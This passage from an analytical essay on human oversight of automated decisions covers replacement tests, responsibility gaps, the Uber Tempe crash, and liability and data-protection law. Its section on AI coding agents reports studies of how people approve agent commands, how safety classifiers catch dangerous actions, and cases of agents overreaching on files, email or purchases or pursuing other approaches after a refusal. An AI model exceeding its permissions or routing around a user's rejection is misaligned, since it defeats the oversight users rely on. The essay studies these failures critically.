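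| Reverses only the errors | 0.29 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reverses 5% at random | 0.29 | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 905 |
| Reverses everything | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 50 |

The replacement test distinguishes all four officials, while the share of uncertainty sorts them into two pairs. But the replacement test requires someone to establish which decisions were right, which is easy for a defective factory part and hard for a disputed housing claim. If the auditor can't tell, the number of changed outcomes still measures influence, but not whether the influence was good.

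The test is also easiest to apply to an accept-or-reject screen. For the menu, "approve" can mean picking the award with the highest score. No answer in the interview amounts to approval, so the auditor would need to enter the program's predicted answer to each question, such as whether the injury rules out work.

An official can also score zero because the program made no mistakes during the period. That score doesn't show whether the official would have noticed one. Auditors can test this by inserting known errors among the real cases.

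The totals also don't show whom the changes affect. Chiodo and colleagues cite research by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on "selective adherence", in which people follow an algorithm's advice when it matches their stereotypes about the person being assessed. An official who does this might improve as many decisions as they make worse, but most of the harmful changes could affect one group of claimants. The auditor should therefore count the changes separately for each group.

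### People who oversee automated advice

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things effective oversight can achieve, from least to most demanding. In a handover, a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the machine together do better than either would alone.

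Synergy seems hard to achieve. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", reports a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. On average, combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can beat the person alone and still fall short of the AI. But it does mean that when the AI is more accurate than the person, adding the person often makes the decisions worse, as it did for the students with the hard task.

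Gaube and colleagues cite 2019 work by Ben Green and Yiling Chen as evidence that overseers can also introduce inaccuracy and bias. Overseers can also leave a machine's errors in place because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it. A person can therefore make outcomes worse by overriding too much or too little, and the number of overrides alone doesn't show which problem they have.

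Some overseers may have almost no effect, however carefully they work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students in a university statistics course. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on what the assistant should have done differently.

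The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before it affected students, so the researchers used it to update the assistant only once during the course. Before that update, a replacement test would have shown that the tutors had no effect on what the assistant told students. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues redesigned the interface, adding a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share them with other tutors. These changes helped with other complaints, but the tutors still doubted their impact. Eight tutors on one course are too few for general conclusions, but a better interface could hardly have given them more influence when the researchers used their feedback only once.

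### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer have produced much larger records of human approval. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

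Users who approve 97% of commands could be careful or careless, since most commands are probably harmless. Telling which requires knowing how many dangerous commands are among the 3% they reject.

The share of uncertainty doesn't help either. The agent always recommends running the command, so knowing its recommendation doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the user's decision. If the recommendation is the only machine variable in the formula, the user's share is 1, whether they reject 3% of requests or 30%.

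Anthropic ran an experiment that comes close to a replacement test. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). Automatic approval would have let all 1,053 commands through, so the testers improved the outcome in those 143 cases and changed nothing in the rest.

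Testers' attention also declined during a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. An organisation that adds requests to increase oversight could therefore reduce it.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, which blocks dangerous-looking actions without consulting the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six that the classifier had let through, so if either could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943.

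Fixing the testers' answer at "approve" would change 143 outcomes without the classifier, but only six with it. The testers and their behaviour are the same in both cases, so a replacement test measures a person's contribution to a particular system, and its result can't be carried over to another.

The comparison warrants some caution. Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative to justify making it the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected, and the experiment contained only commands chosen for being clearly dangerous.

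Anthropic's data on real use points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and conceded that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

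### Why approval becomes routine

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. In both cases the agent proposes something and the user accepts or rejects it, so the number of real queries doesn't explain the difference. A plan comes up less often, covers more of the work, and describes it in terms the user cares about, any of which might contribute to the higher rejection rate.

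Permission requests can be hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and the files they work on. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and uninformative requests played a part in 31. For example, a request to run `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the user has causal power but lacks epistemic access.

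In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. This appears to be common. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. A product can therefore offer control over every action even though many of its users have turned that control off.

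*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust it more. One practitioner said that after they had refused several requests, the agent kept going with another approach, and they could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit they had meant to set.

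Counting rejections would overstate this person's influence, because an agent may still reach the same result by another route. The agent's response to a rejection also affects how to classify the design. A rejection that ends the task is just a stop, but one that makes the agent look for another solution can change which results are possible, so the request is a real query.

### Deciding in advance

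One remedy for tiresome requests is to let people set rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who weren't software professionals. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, involving things like email, purchases and private data. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

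Yan assigned each participant to one of three designs. The first required the participant's approval for every action. In the second, a model reviewed each action. In the third, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The group that set rules did worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that decided on each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review. Its participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the agent acted. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about (67%), while the group that decided on each action approved 96 of 238 (40%).

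The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, and participants approved a larger fraction of the overreach, even though fewer interruptions might have been expected to make them more careful about those that remained. Perhaps having written a rule made them feel protected, but the study can't establish the cause because the three designs differed in several ways.

Approving each action gave participants in Yan's study much more influence than Anthropic's testers had. If the participants had approved every request, all 238 excessive actions would have gone ahead. They prevented 142 of these, or 60%, while Anthropic's testers prevented 13.6%. Both groups had the same formal power to accept or reject, but Yan's participants saw 18 requests in plain language and had judged some examples beforehand, while the testers were approving technical commands during other work.

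None of these experiments compares an accept-or-reject screen, a menu and a dialogue by giving each to a different group with the same cases. Yan comes closest, but all three designs in that study end with an action either going ahead or not. The experiments therefore can't confirm Chiodo and colleagues' expectation that involved interaction leads to better control. They do show that people working with designs of the same class can differ greatly in how much they influence outcomes.

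### Five kinds of failure

Chiodo and colleagues recommend combining their classes with a list of ways human involvement fails. They sort the failures into five categories, ordered from purely technical to social. They developed the list from the consultations with AI startups and longer workshops at three other companies, then compared it with existing research.

| Where the failure occurs | Examples | What came up in the consultations |
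|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Unexpected inputs, biased or wrong outputs | Developers already understood these well |
| Process and workflow | Too little power or time for the human, late notification | Whether to give each client a separate encryption key in case someone loses one |
| Human–machine interface | Incomplete or incomprehensible outputs, poor training | The colour and lettering of warnings |
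| Human component | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | Users uploading sensitive data to poorly secured storage |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws, pressure from society or the workplace | How contracts divide liability between a software provider and its business customers |

Dividing what the startups called "human error" among the last four rows makes it easier to see what a company could change. Sterz and colleagues use only three categories (technical design, the human and the environment). Chiodo and colleagues chose five because many of the startups' problems arose at the boundaries between those three.

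The consultations are a reasonable source of ideas about what can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does. One person conducted them, and the paper doesn't report how many startups raised each problem. The discussions also covered failures that developers could imagine, which may differ from those that occur once a system is in use.

Chiodo and colleagues expect different failures in each class. In trivial monitoring, the human has little to do, so they may get tired, trust the machine too much, or lack the courage to stop it. For example, the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018 had gone 19 minutes without a task. The design may also hide that the human has too little power, and the machine's errors can go unchecked.

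In an endpoint action, the outcome depends on one human judgment, and no later step will correct it. A confusing or incomplete screen, or a bias in the person's judgment, can therefore do great damage. The timing of the machine's prompt also matters, because the person needs time to think.

Interaction can go wrong in more ways when the human is more involved. Long interaction can cause fatigue and accumulating bias, the roles may be unclear, and the machine may adapt to its user in unintended ways. Many exchanges can also look like deep involvement when few of them affect the result.

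These expectations are plausible, but the evidence fits them only loosely. The decline from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers looks like the fatigue that Chiodo and colleagues expect in trivial monitoring. But it came from answering many requests, which people could also have to do with a menu or a dialogue. The opaque requests in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* are interface failures, which Chiodo and colleagues associate mainly with endpoint actions, but these users could only accept or reject. How many questions a person gets in a day, and whether they can understand them, may predict failures better than the class of oversight does.

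### The fire alarm at Notre-Dame

The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 illustrates four of the five categories. Chiodo and colleagues class the cathedral's alarm system as an endpoint action and base their account on press reports. The system detected the fire, which was its main function.

The alarm system then sent the monitoring office a short message that reported a fire but not its exact location. Chiodo and colleagues count this as an interface failure. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job and working unsupervised. He phoned a guard, who had to climb to the attic to check, which took about six minutes.

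The guard took the wrong staircase and ended up in the attic of the sacristy, an adjacent building. The employee phoned his manager instead of the fire brigade but couldn't reach him. When the manager called back, he sent the guard to the attic of the cathedral, where the fire was already raging. The staff called the fire brigade more than 30 minutes after the first alarm.

Chiodo and colleagues attribute the six-minute climb and the lack of support to the process, and the call to the manager partly to a lack of courage. They count the French practice of not connecting fire alarms directly to the fire brigade, which is meant to avoid false callouts, among unreasonable laws. These labels are debatable, since a new employee who asks his manager before calling the fire brigade to a famous cathedral may think he is following the rules. In that case, the failure lies in his training.

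The replacement test swaps the staff's decision for a fixed answer, here "call the fire brigade". The call would then have gone out over 30 minutes earlier, so the human step made the outcome worse. But one fire isn't enough to judge the design. A fair test would cover every alarm over many years, including all the false ones where the check saved the fire brigade a journey.

Changing the machine might also have led to a faster response, even with the same staff. If the message had specified the attic of the cathedral and the guard had gone straight there, he could have confirmed the fire within about ten minutes. The employee, with no more experience or authority than before, might then have called the fire brigade some 20 minutes sooner.

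## Who is responsible when a decision made with a human goes wrong?

At Notre-Dame, an inexperienced employee, a lost guard, an absent manager and whoever designed the alarm message all contributed to the delay. It is hard to say which of them, if any, was responsible. When no single agent is responsible for an outcome, philosophers call it a *responsibility gap*. Chiodo and colleagues argue that involving a person more deeply makes a decision easier to explain but also makes such gaps more likely.

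### Explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it

Their argument has four steps:

1. Each real query reveals part of the machine's work. One large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones, so it is easier to explain what went into the result.
2. The person's answer changes what the machine does next, and the machine's next question changes how the person sees the case and what they answer later.
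3. As the chain gets longer, it becomes harder to tell which step had the most effect. A log records who contributed what, but not how much each contribution mattered.
4. With a confirmation screen or a menu, the person decides at the start whether to use the machine and at the end what to do with its output, so their effect is clear.

Chiodo and colleagues conclude that there is an "unavoidable explainability–responsibility trade-off". The clearer the intermediate steps of a process are, the harder it is to tell who is responsible.

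The third step is weaker than it looks. Suppose the official in the welfare interview answers that the injury rules out work and that the claimant can rely on the brother's money, so the claimant gets a partial award, but the brother stopped paying months ago. Anyone with the log can see which answer was wrong, and anyone with the program can rerun it with the right answer and get a full award.

Responsibility is hard to assign when a wrong answer comes early in a long dialogue, because the right answer might have led to questions that the official never saw, and nobody knows how the official would have answered them. Chiodo and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the "indeterminism of the computation tree", but a deterministic machine has only one path to follow once a log contains the person's actual answers. A machine that adapts to its user or makes unrecorded random choices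 adds to the problem.

The fourth step covers only the human's effect on the decision. If an official confirms a wrong award, it is clear that they could have stopped it, but not whether the error came from bad data, a programming mistake or an unclear rule. The designers' responsibility may be just as unclear as it is in a long dialogue.

The argument also equates having a large effect with being responsible. An official who truthfully reports that an injury rules out work may determine most of the result without doing anything wrong. Testing the trade-off requires a definition of responsibility.

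### Responsibility as a missed chance to prevent the outcome

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) model a decision that ends in either Yes or No as a tree with a set of agents, which they call a *decision-making mechanism*. The agents may be people or machines. At each fork, every agent chooses an action, and the combination of actions determines the next point, although some agents' actions may make no difference. Unlike a computation tree, which forks only at the human's answers, this tree can also fork at a machine's choices.

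An agent can *secure* an outcome from some point if they have a strategy that leads to it whatever the others do. To find these points, one works backwards from the ends of the tree. Let $\mathrm{win}_a(o)$ be the set of points from which agent $a$ can secure outcome $o$. It contains every end point with the outcome $o$. An earlier point $v$ belongs to it if $a$ has an action $d$ there such that

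$$\mathrm{Next}^a_d(v) \subseteq \mathrm{win}_a(o),$$

where $\mathrm{Next}^a_d(v)$ is the set of points that could come next if $a$ chooses $d$.

An agent is *responsible* for the outcome if, at some point on the path the decision took, they could have ensured the opposite outcome.

Naumov and Tao illustrate this with the launch of American Minuteman missiles. The President must authorise a launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because each of them could have prevented it. Now suppose an enemy attacks and the President doesn't authorise a launch. Nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because the President couldn't guarantee that both officers would turn their keys, and the officers couldn't launch without the President's authorisation.

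The definition relies on the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao take this principle from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in order to reject it. Frankfurt imagined someone who freely does what a hidden manipulator would otherwise have forced them to do. That person had no alternative but still seems responsible. Similarly, if either of two officials can refuse a claim and both do so out of spite, neither could have guaranteed payment, so neither is responsible under Naumov and Tao's definition. The definition identifies who had the power to prevent an outcome, which is only part of what people usually mean by responsibility.

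### The elected dictatorship

Naumov and Tao call an agent a *dictator* at a point if the agent can secure Yes from there and can also secure No. A mechanism is an *elected dictatorship* if every path from the start to an end contains a point where some agent is a dictator. The dictator may differ from path to path.

In one example, a dean can answer yes or no to a proposal, or leave it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. The dean starts as a "dictator", someone who can settle the result alone, and is therefore responsible for whatever the committee decides, even if the decision is unpopular. No committee member is responsible, because none could have secured a result alone.

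One theorem states that when everyone knows all earlier moves, a decision-making mechanism has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

One half is easy to prove, because if a path contains a dictator, that agent could have ensured the opposite outcome and is therefore responsible.

For the other half, suppose a mechanism has no gap. Any path has a first point where some agent, say Ann, can secure an outcome, say Yes. If Ann can also secure No there, she is a dictator. If she can't, she can follow her strategy for Yes while the others act so that she never gets a chance to secure No. The decision then ends in Yes, and Ann could never have secured No. Nobody else could have either, because before that point nobody could secure any outcome, and from then on Ann could guarantee Yes, so no one else could guarantee No. So nobody is responsible for this Yes, which contradicts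 the assumption that there is no gap.

### Proposals, free choices and dialogues

The theorem applies directly to oversight designs. Suppose a program goes through housing claims and, for each one, either proposes a payment or doesn't. An official then approves or rejects each proposed payment.

| What happens | Result | Could the program have secured the opposite? | Could the official? |
|---|---|---|---|
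| No proposal | Not paid | No, the official might have rejected the proposal | No, the official had no say |
| Proposal, then rejection | Not paid | No | Yes, by approving |
| Proposal, then approval | Paid | Yes, by not proposing | Yes, by rejecting |

The first row is a responsibility gap because nobody is responsible, in this sense, for a payment that the program never proposes. These claims are also easy to miss because the official sees only the proposals.

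*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a real procedure with the same form. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it. But the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. If the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither the board nor the governor is responsible for the execution. The same would be true with the roles reversed if the governor decided first.

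One could reply that a board that refuses clemency is responsible because it makes the execution certain. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge this as another form of responsibility, called "seeing to it" that something happens. In that sense, the program or its designer is responsible for the payments the program doesn't propose.

The gap can also disappear if the tree starts earlier. A manager who could have paid or refused each claim personally, but handed them all to the program and the official, is in the same position as the dean. The manager is responsible for every result, including those for claims that nobody proposed.

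Even without the manager, the gap disappears if the program passes every claim to the official, who is free to pay or refuse it. The official is then a dictator on every path. This holds even with the confirmation screen, provided every claim reaches it and a stopped claim counts as unpaid. Trivial monitoring, the class with the least human influence, can therefore be free of gaps.

In the welfare interview, the program follows fixed rules and the official makes all the choices. From the first question onwards, the official can secure a full award or prevent one, so they are responsible for the result. They would still be responsible if the interview had twenty more questions, as long as they could secure either result at the start.

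Now suppose one official answers the question about the injury and another answers the follow-up. If the first official answers that the injury doesn't rule out work, a full award becomes impossible. The first official couldn't have secured a full award, because the second might have answered that the claimant could rely on the brother's money. The second couldn't have secured one either. Dividing the same questions between two officials therefore creates a gap.

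### Knowing how to get a result

The ability to secure an outcome is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to do it. Naumov and Tao use the example of drawing straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks the left or the right one. The other choice would certainly have produced the other result, so the basic definition makes Bob responsible. But he couldn't have known which straw was which, so it seems wrong to blame him.

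In such cases, responsibility requires that the agent knew a strategy for preventing the outcome. The theorem then no longer holds in its simple form. It is still sufficient for avoiding a responsibility gap, but no longer necessary, that every path contains a point where some agent knows how to secure either outcome. The necessary condition is weaker. On every path, some agent must at some point know how to secure one outcome and have a strategy for the other, even if the agent doesn't know that strategy.

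In a dialogue, an official who doesn't know which answers lead to which award may be unable to aim for a particular award, like the bank clerk whose screen doesn't show the interest rates. If the program explains what each answer will do, the official knows how to get each award and becomes responsible for the result, which closes the gap in responsibility.

A strategy may also require dishonesty. An official who truthfully answers that an injury rules out work could have prevented the award only by lying. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, the lie is an available action. If only honest answers counted, the official might have no choice, and whoever wrote the rules would be responsible for the award.

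The theorem doesn't directly refute the trade-off, because Chiodo and colleagues ask which step contributed most to an outcome, while Naumov and Tao ask who could have prevented it. But it shows that calling the trade-off "unavoidable" is too strong. An interview with one official and published rules can be easy to explain and free of gaps, while an opaque program that only sometimes proposes a payment is hard to explain and has a gap. Long dialogues may often make responsibility harder to assign, but that depends on who takes part, what they know and what the system records.

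For yes-or-no decisions with full information, the theorem imposes a different trade-off, because avoiding gaps limits how far power can be shared. An organisation can avoid every gap only if, on each path, one agent at some point has the power to settle the matter either way. This trade-off doesn't extend to decisions with three possible results. Naumov and Tao give an example in which one agent can prevent any particular result but nobody can guarantee one, so there is neither a gap nor a dictator.

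A mechanism without gaps may still leave several people responsible at once, as in the last row of the table. Jiang and Naumov call this *diffusion* of responsibility and warn that it can lead to a "circle of blame", in which everyone blames someone else.

They also show that checking for gaps is hard. Ruling out a gap requires showing that in *every* course of events that ends badly, *some* agent had an action that would have prevented the harm *whatever* the later agents did. A computer can check this quickly if the whole tree of possible actions is written out, but the tree can be exponentially large. For mechanisms given as a short logical formula, the problem is among the hardest in the class $\Pi_3$, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

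### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Chiodo and colleagues use the crash as their main example of trivial monitoring. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

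| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| 2.6 | After several changes, the system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency but holds back from braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
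| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The system detected Herzberg early but didn't correctly predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't use them in the prediction. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

When the system recognised the emergency, it could have avoided the crash only by braking harder than its designers allowed. They had also programmed it to wait one second in such situations, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to take over during that second, but the system gave no alert until the second had passed. The car then didn't brake hard, because the designers allowed emergency braking only when it could prevent a collision, not to make one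 less severe.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

The NTSB also listed several of Uber's failures as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing them. It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard system avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also criticised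 Arizona's weak supervision of such tests and noted that Herzberg had crossed unsafely while impaired by drugs.

This account differs from Chiodo and colleagues' in two respects. They list fatigue among the failures, but the NTSB ruled it out. They also stress that the alert gave the operator virtually no time to take control. That is true, but her job was to watch the road, where she could have seen Herzberg several seconds earlier. There is better support for their broader complaint that Uber expected too much of her. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and tend to miss more of them when failures are rare.

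In Naumov and Tao's terms, the crash involves diffusion of responsibility rather than a responsibility gap. The operator could probably have prevented it by watching the road. Uber could have prevented it by not testing on public roads, and probably also by leaving Volvo's automatic braking on. According to the trade-off argument, responsibility should be easy to assign when the human's task is trivial monitoring. The operator's failure was easy to identify, but that didn't settle how responsible Uber was.

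### Who faced legal consequences

Chiodo and colleagues write that "both criminal and civil liability fell on the Uber employee" and that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way. The records support the claim about criminal liability.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney concluded in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but did not explain why (Polk, 2019). Polk returned the case and recommended that an expert analyse what the operator would or should have seen.

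Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, according to the local television station ABC15, but she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Newsday (2023) reported that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation on 28 July 2023. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Probation Sentencing Order* (2023) also records her guilty plea to endangerment committed on the date of the crash.

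*The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Stamp, 2024), Chiodo and colleagues' source for the case, argues that Uber should also have faced prosecution for negligent homicide. Because the operator's case ended in a plea, no court examined how far the company had contributed to the death.

The claim about civil liability does not fit the record. Uber settled with Herzberg's daughter and husband 11 days after the crash (Reuters, 2018). *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reports that the family's lawyer didn't disclose the terms. The settlement shows that the company had to deal with the family's claim, though it isn't a court's finding that Uber was liable. Stamp's abstract likewise describes only *criminal* responsibility as falling on the operator alone. After the decision not to prosecute Uber, the law academic Phillip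 Morgan pointed out in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* that the company could still face other forms of legal liability.

### The moral crumple zone

The crash has become a standard example of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure and so shields the organisation behind it. The operator in Tempe fits this description only in part, because she could probably have prevented the crash and Uber didn't force her to watch a television show. Blaming her is therefore reasonable, but misleading if it diverts attention from everyone else who could have prevented the crash. She was the only one to face criminal punishment, although the NTSB traced her distraction partly to Uber's poor supervision.

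A person can also be blamed whichever way they decide. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare and housing. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it turns out to discriminate. Htin argues that a regulator who assigns people a task they can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to fail.

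### How people assign blame

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments on whether the type of loop affects whom ordinary people blame. The 780 participants read about a hospital AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. They rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

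In the first experiment, with 260 participants, the nurse was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. Ratings for the AI system were almost the same in all three versions. Ratings for the nurse, the IT staff and the board were very similar whether the nurse was in or on the loop, but differed clearly when the nurse was out of the loop. For the nurse, the difference was more than 1.39 standard deviations, which is very large.

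So participants largely ignored the central distinction in Baum and Laux's scheme. They apparently cared more about whether the nurse had any role in the decision.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing. When the system failed to meet them, participants shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board. These effects were statistically significant but fairly small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board. Whether the system met the conditions made no significant difference to the ratings for the nurse.

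Participants noticed the bad design and blamed the people behind it more, but they didn't blame the nurse any less. This is consistent with people treating operators as moral crumple zones. The experiments used a single fictional case, though, and a jury would hear far more evidence. The experiments also didn't vary how many questions the system asked, so they don't test whether people find responsibility harder to assign when the interaction is more involved.

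### Borrowing from the asbestos cases

To stop courts from making the human a scapegoat, Chiodo and colleagues propose borrowing from British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer that asbestos can cause. Many claimants had worked for several employers who had negligently exposed them to asbestos. A claimant normally has to prove that a particular defendant caused the harm, but doctors couldn't tell which employer's asbestos had triggered the disease.

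In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, allowed claims against any employer that had materially increased the risk of mesothelioma. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it limited each employer's liability to its share of that risk. Later that year, Parliament reversed this limit for mesothelioma through the Compensation Act 2006, which lets a claimant recover the full amount from one employer, which can then seek contributions from the others.

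Suppose the damages are £200,000 and a worker had 30% of their exposure at employer A, 50% at employer B and 20% at employer C. Under *Barker*, A owes £60,000, B owes £100,000 and C owes £40,000. If B is bankrupt and uninsured, the worker gets only £100,000. Under the Act, the worker can claim the whole £200,000 from A, and A bears the risk that B can't pay.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat harm from an involved interaction similarly. Anyone who materially increased the risk of failure, for example by training staff badly, overworking them or using extremely biased data, could be liable. A technology company then couldn't escape liability just because nobody could tell which step in a long dialogue had caused the harm.

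Some legal scholars criticise the asbestos decisions for relying on public policy rather than legal principle. Chiodo and colleagues cite one such critique from 2003, but reply that there are equally strong policy reasons not to let one person take all the blame.

The shares would also be hard to calculate. Years of exposure to asbestos provide a rough common measure, but there is no obvious way to compare a tired official with a biased data set. Counting each party's steps in the dialogue wouldn't help, because a single wrong answer can matter more than 50 correct ones.

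The asbestos rule also exists because medical knowledge is limited, whereas a developer can often make software traceable by keeping logs and recording random choices. Htin describes an alternative in the EU's Product Liability Directive. If a system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove that it caused the harm, the court must presume that it did, and the company can rebut this with evidence such as logs. That rule gives companies a reason to keep good records and doesn't require the court to calculate shares.

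Even with proof of causation, a victim suing for negligence must show that the defendant was careless. Htin uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Uber's cameras were already recording its operators, so reviewing some of the footage would have cost little compared with the risk of a fatal crash. But $P$ and $B$ are often hard to estimate for AI systems, as Htin acknowledges.

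The asbestos rule could work against the people it is meant to protect, because an inattentive operator also increases the risk. If a victim could recover full damages from any contributor, they could potentially recover them from the operator. This may matter little in practice for employees, since employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work and have more money, but someone who supervises their own self-driving car has no employer to pay for them.

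The rule would not have helped the operator in Tempe either. Investigators reconstructed that crash to a fraction of a second, so causation was less uncertain than in the asbestos cases. She also faced a criminal charge, while the asbestos cases only determine who pays compensation.

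## Which kinds of human involvement does the law accept?

Liability rules determine who pays after harm occurs. Data protection law and the EU's AI Act also impose duties on organisations beforehand, including some that concern human involvement. None of the legal texts mentions real queries or reductions, so it takes some interpretation to work out which class of design would satisfy them.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

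The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of a website that automatically refuses a credit application.

In practice, this is a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

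Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person. Regulators rejected early on the literal reading, under which one click might be enough. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. It said reviewers must weigh up the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and must have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

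Chiodo and colleagues conclude that Article 22 generally prohibits trivial monitoring and that the guidance in effect requires an endpoint action. The first conclusion is plausible, except where Article 22's exceptions apply and in offices where a colleague decides stopped claims from scratch.

The second conclusion is too narrow, because the guidance doesn't require the person's answer to be the output. The welfare interview could qualify, and so could the bank clerk whose rating a program turns into an interest rate. The menu of three awards might not qualify if the official always clicks the highest-scoring one, since the guidance also covers how reviewers behave. Article 22 seems to require at least one real query in each case, but that alone isn't enough.

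### What the EU's top court decided about SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. The dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA.

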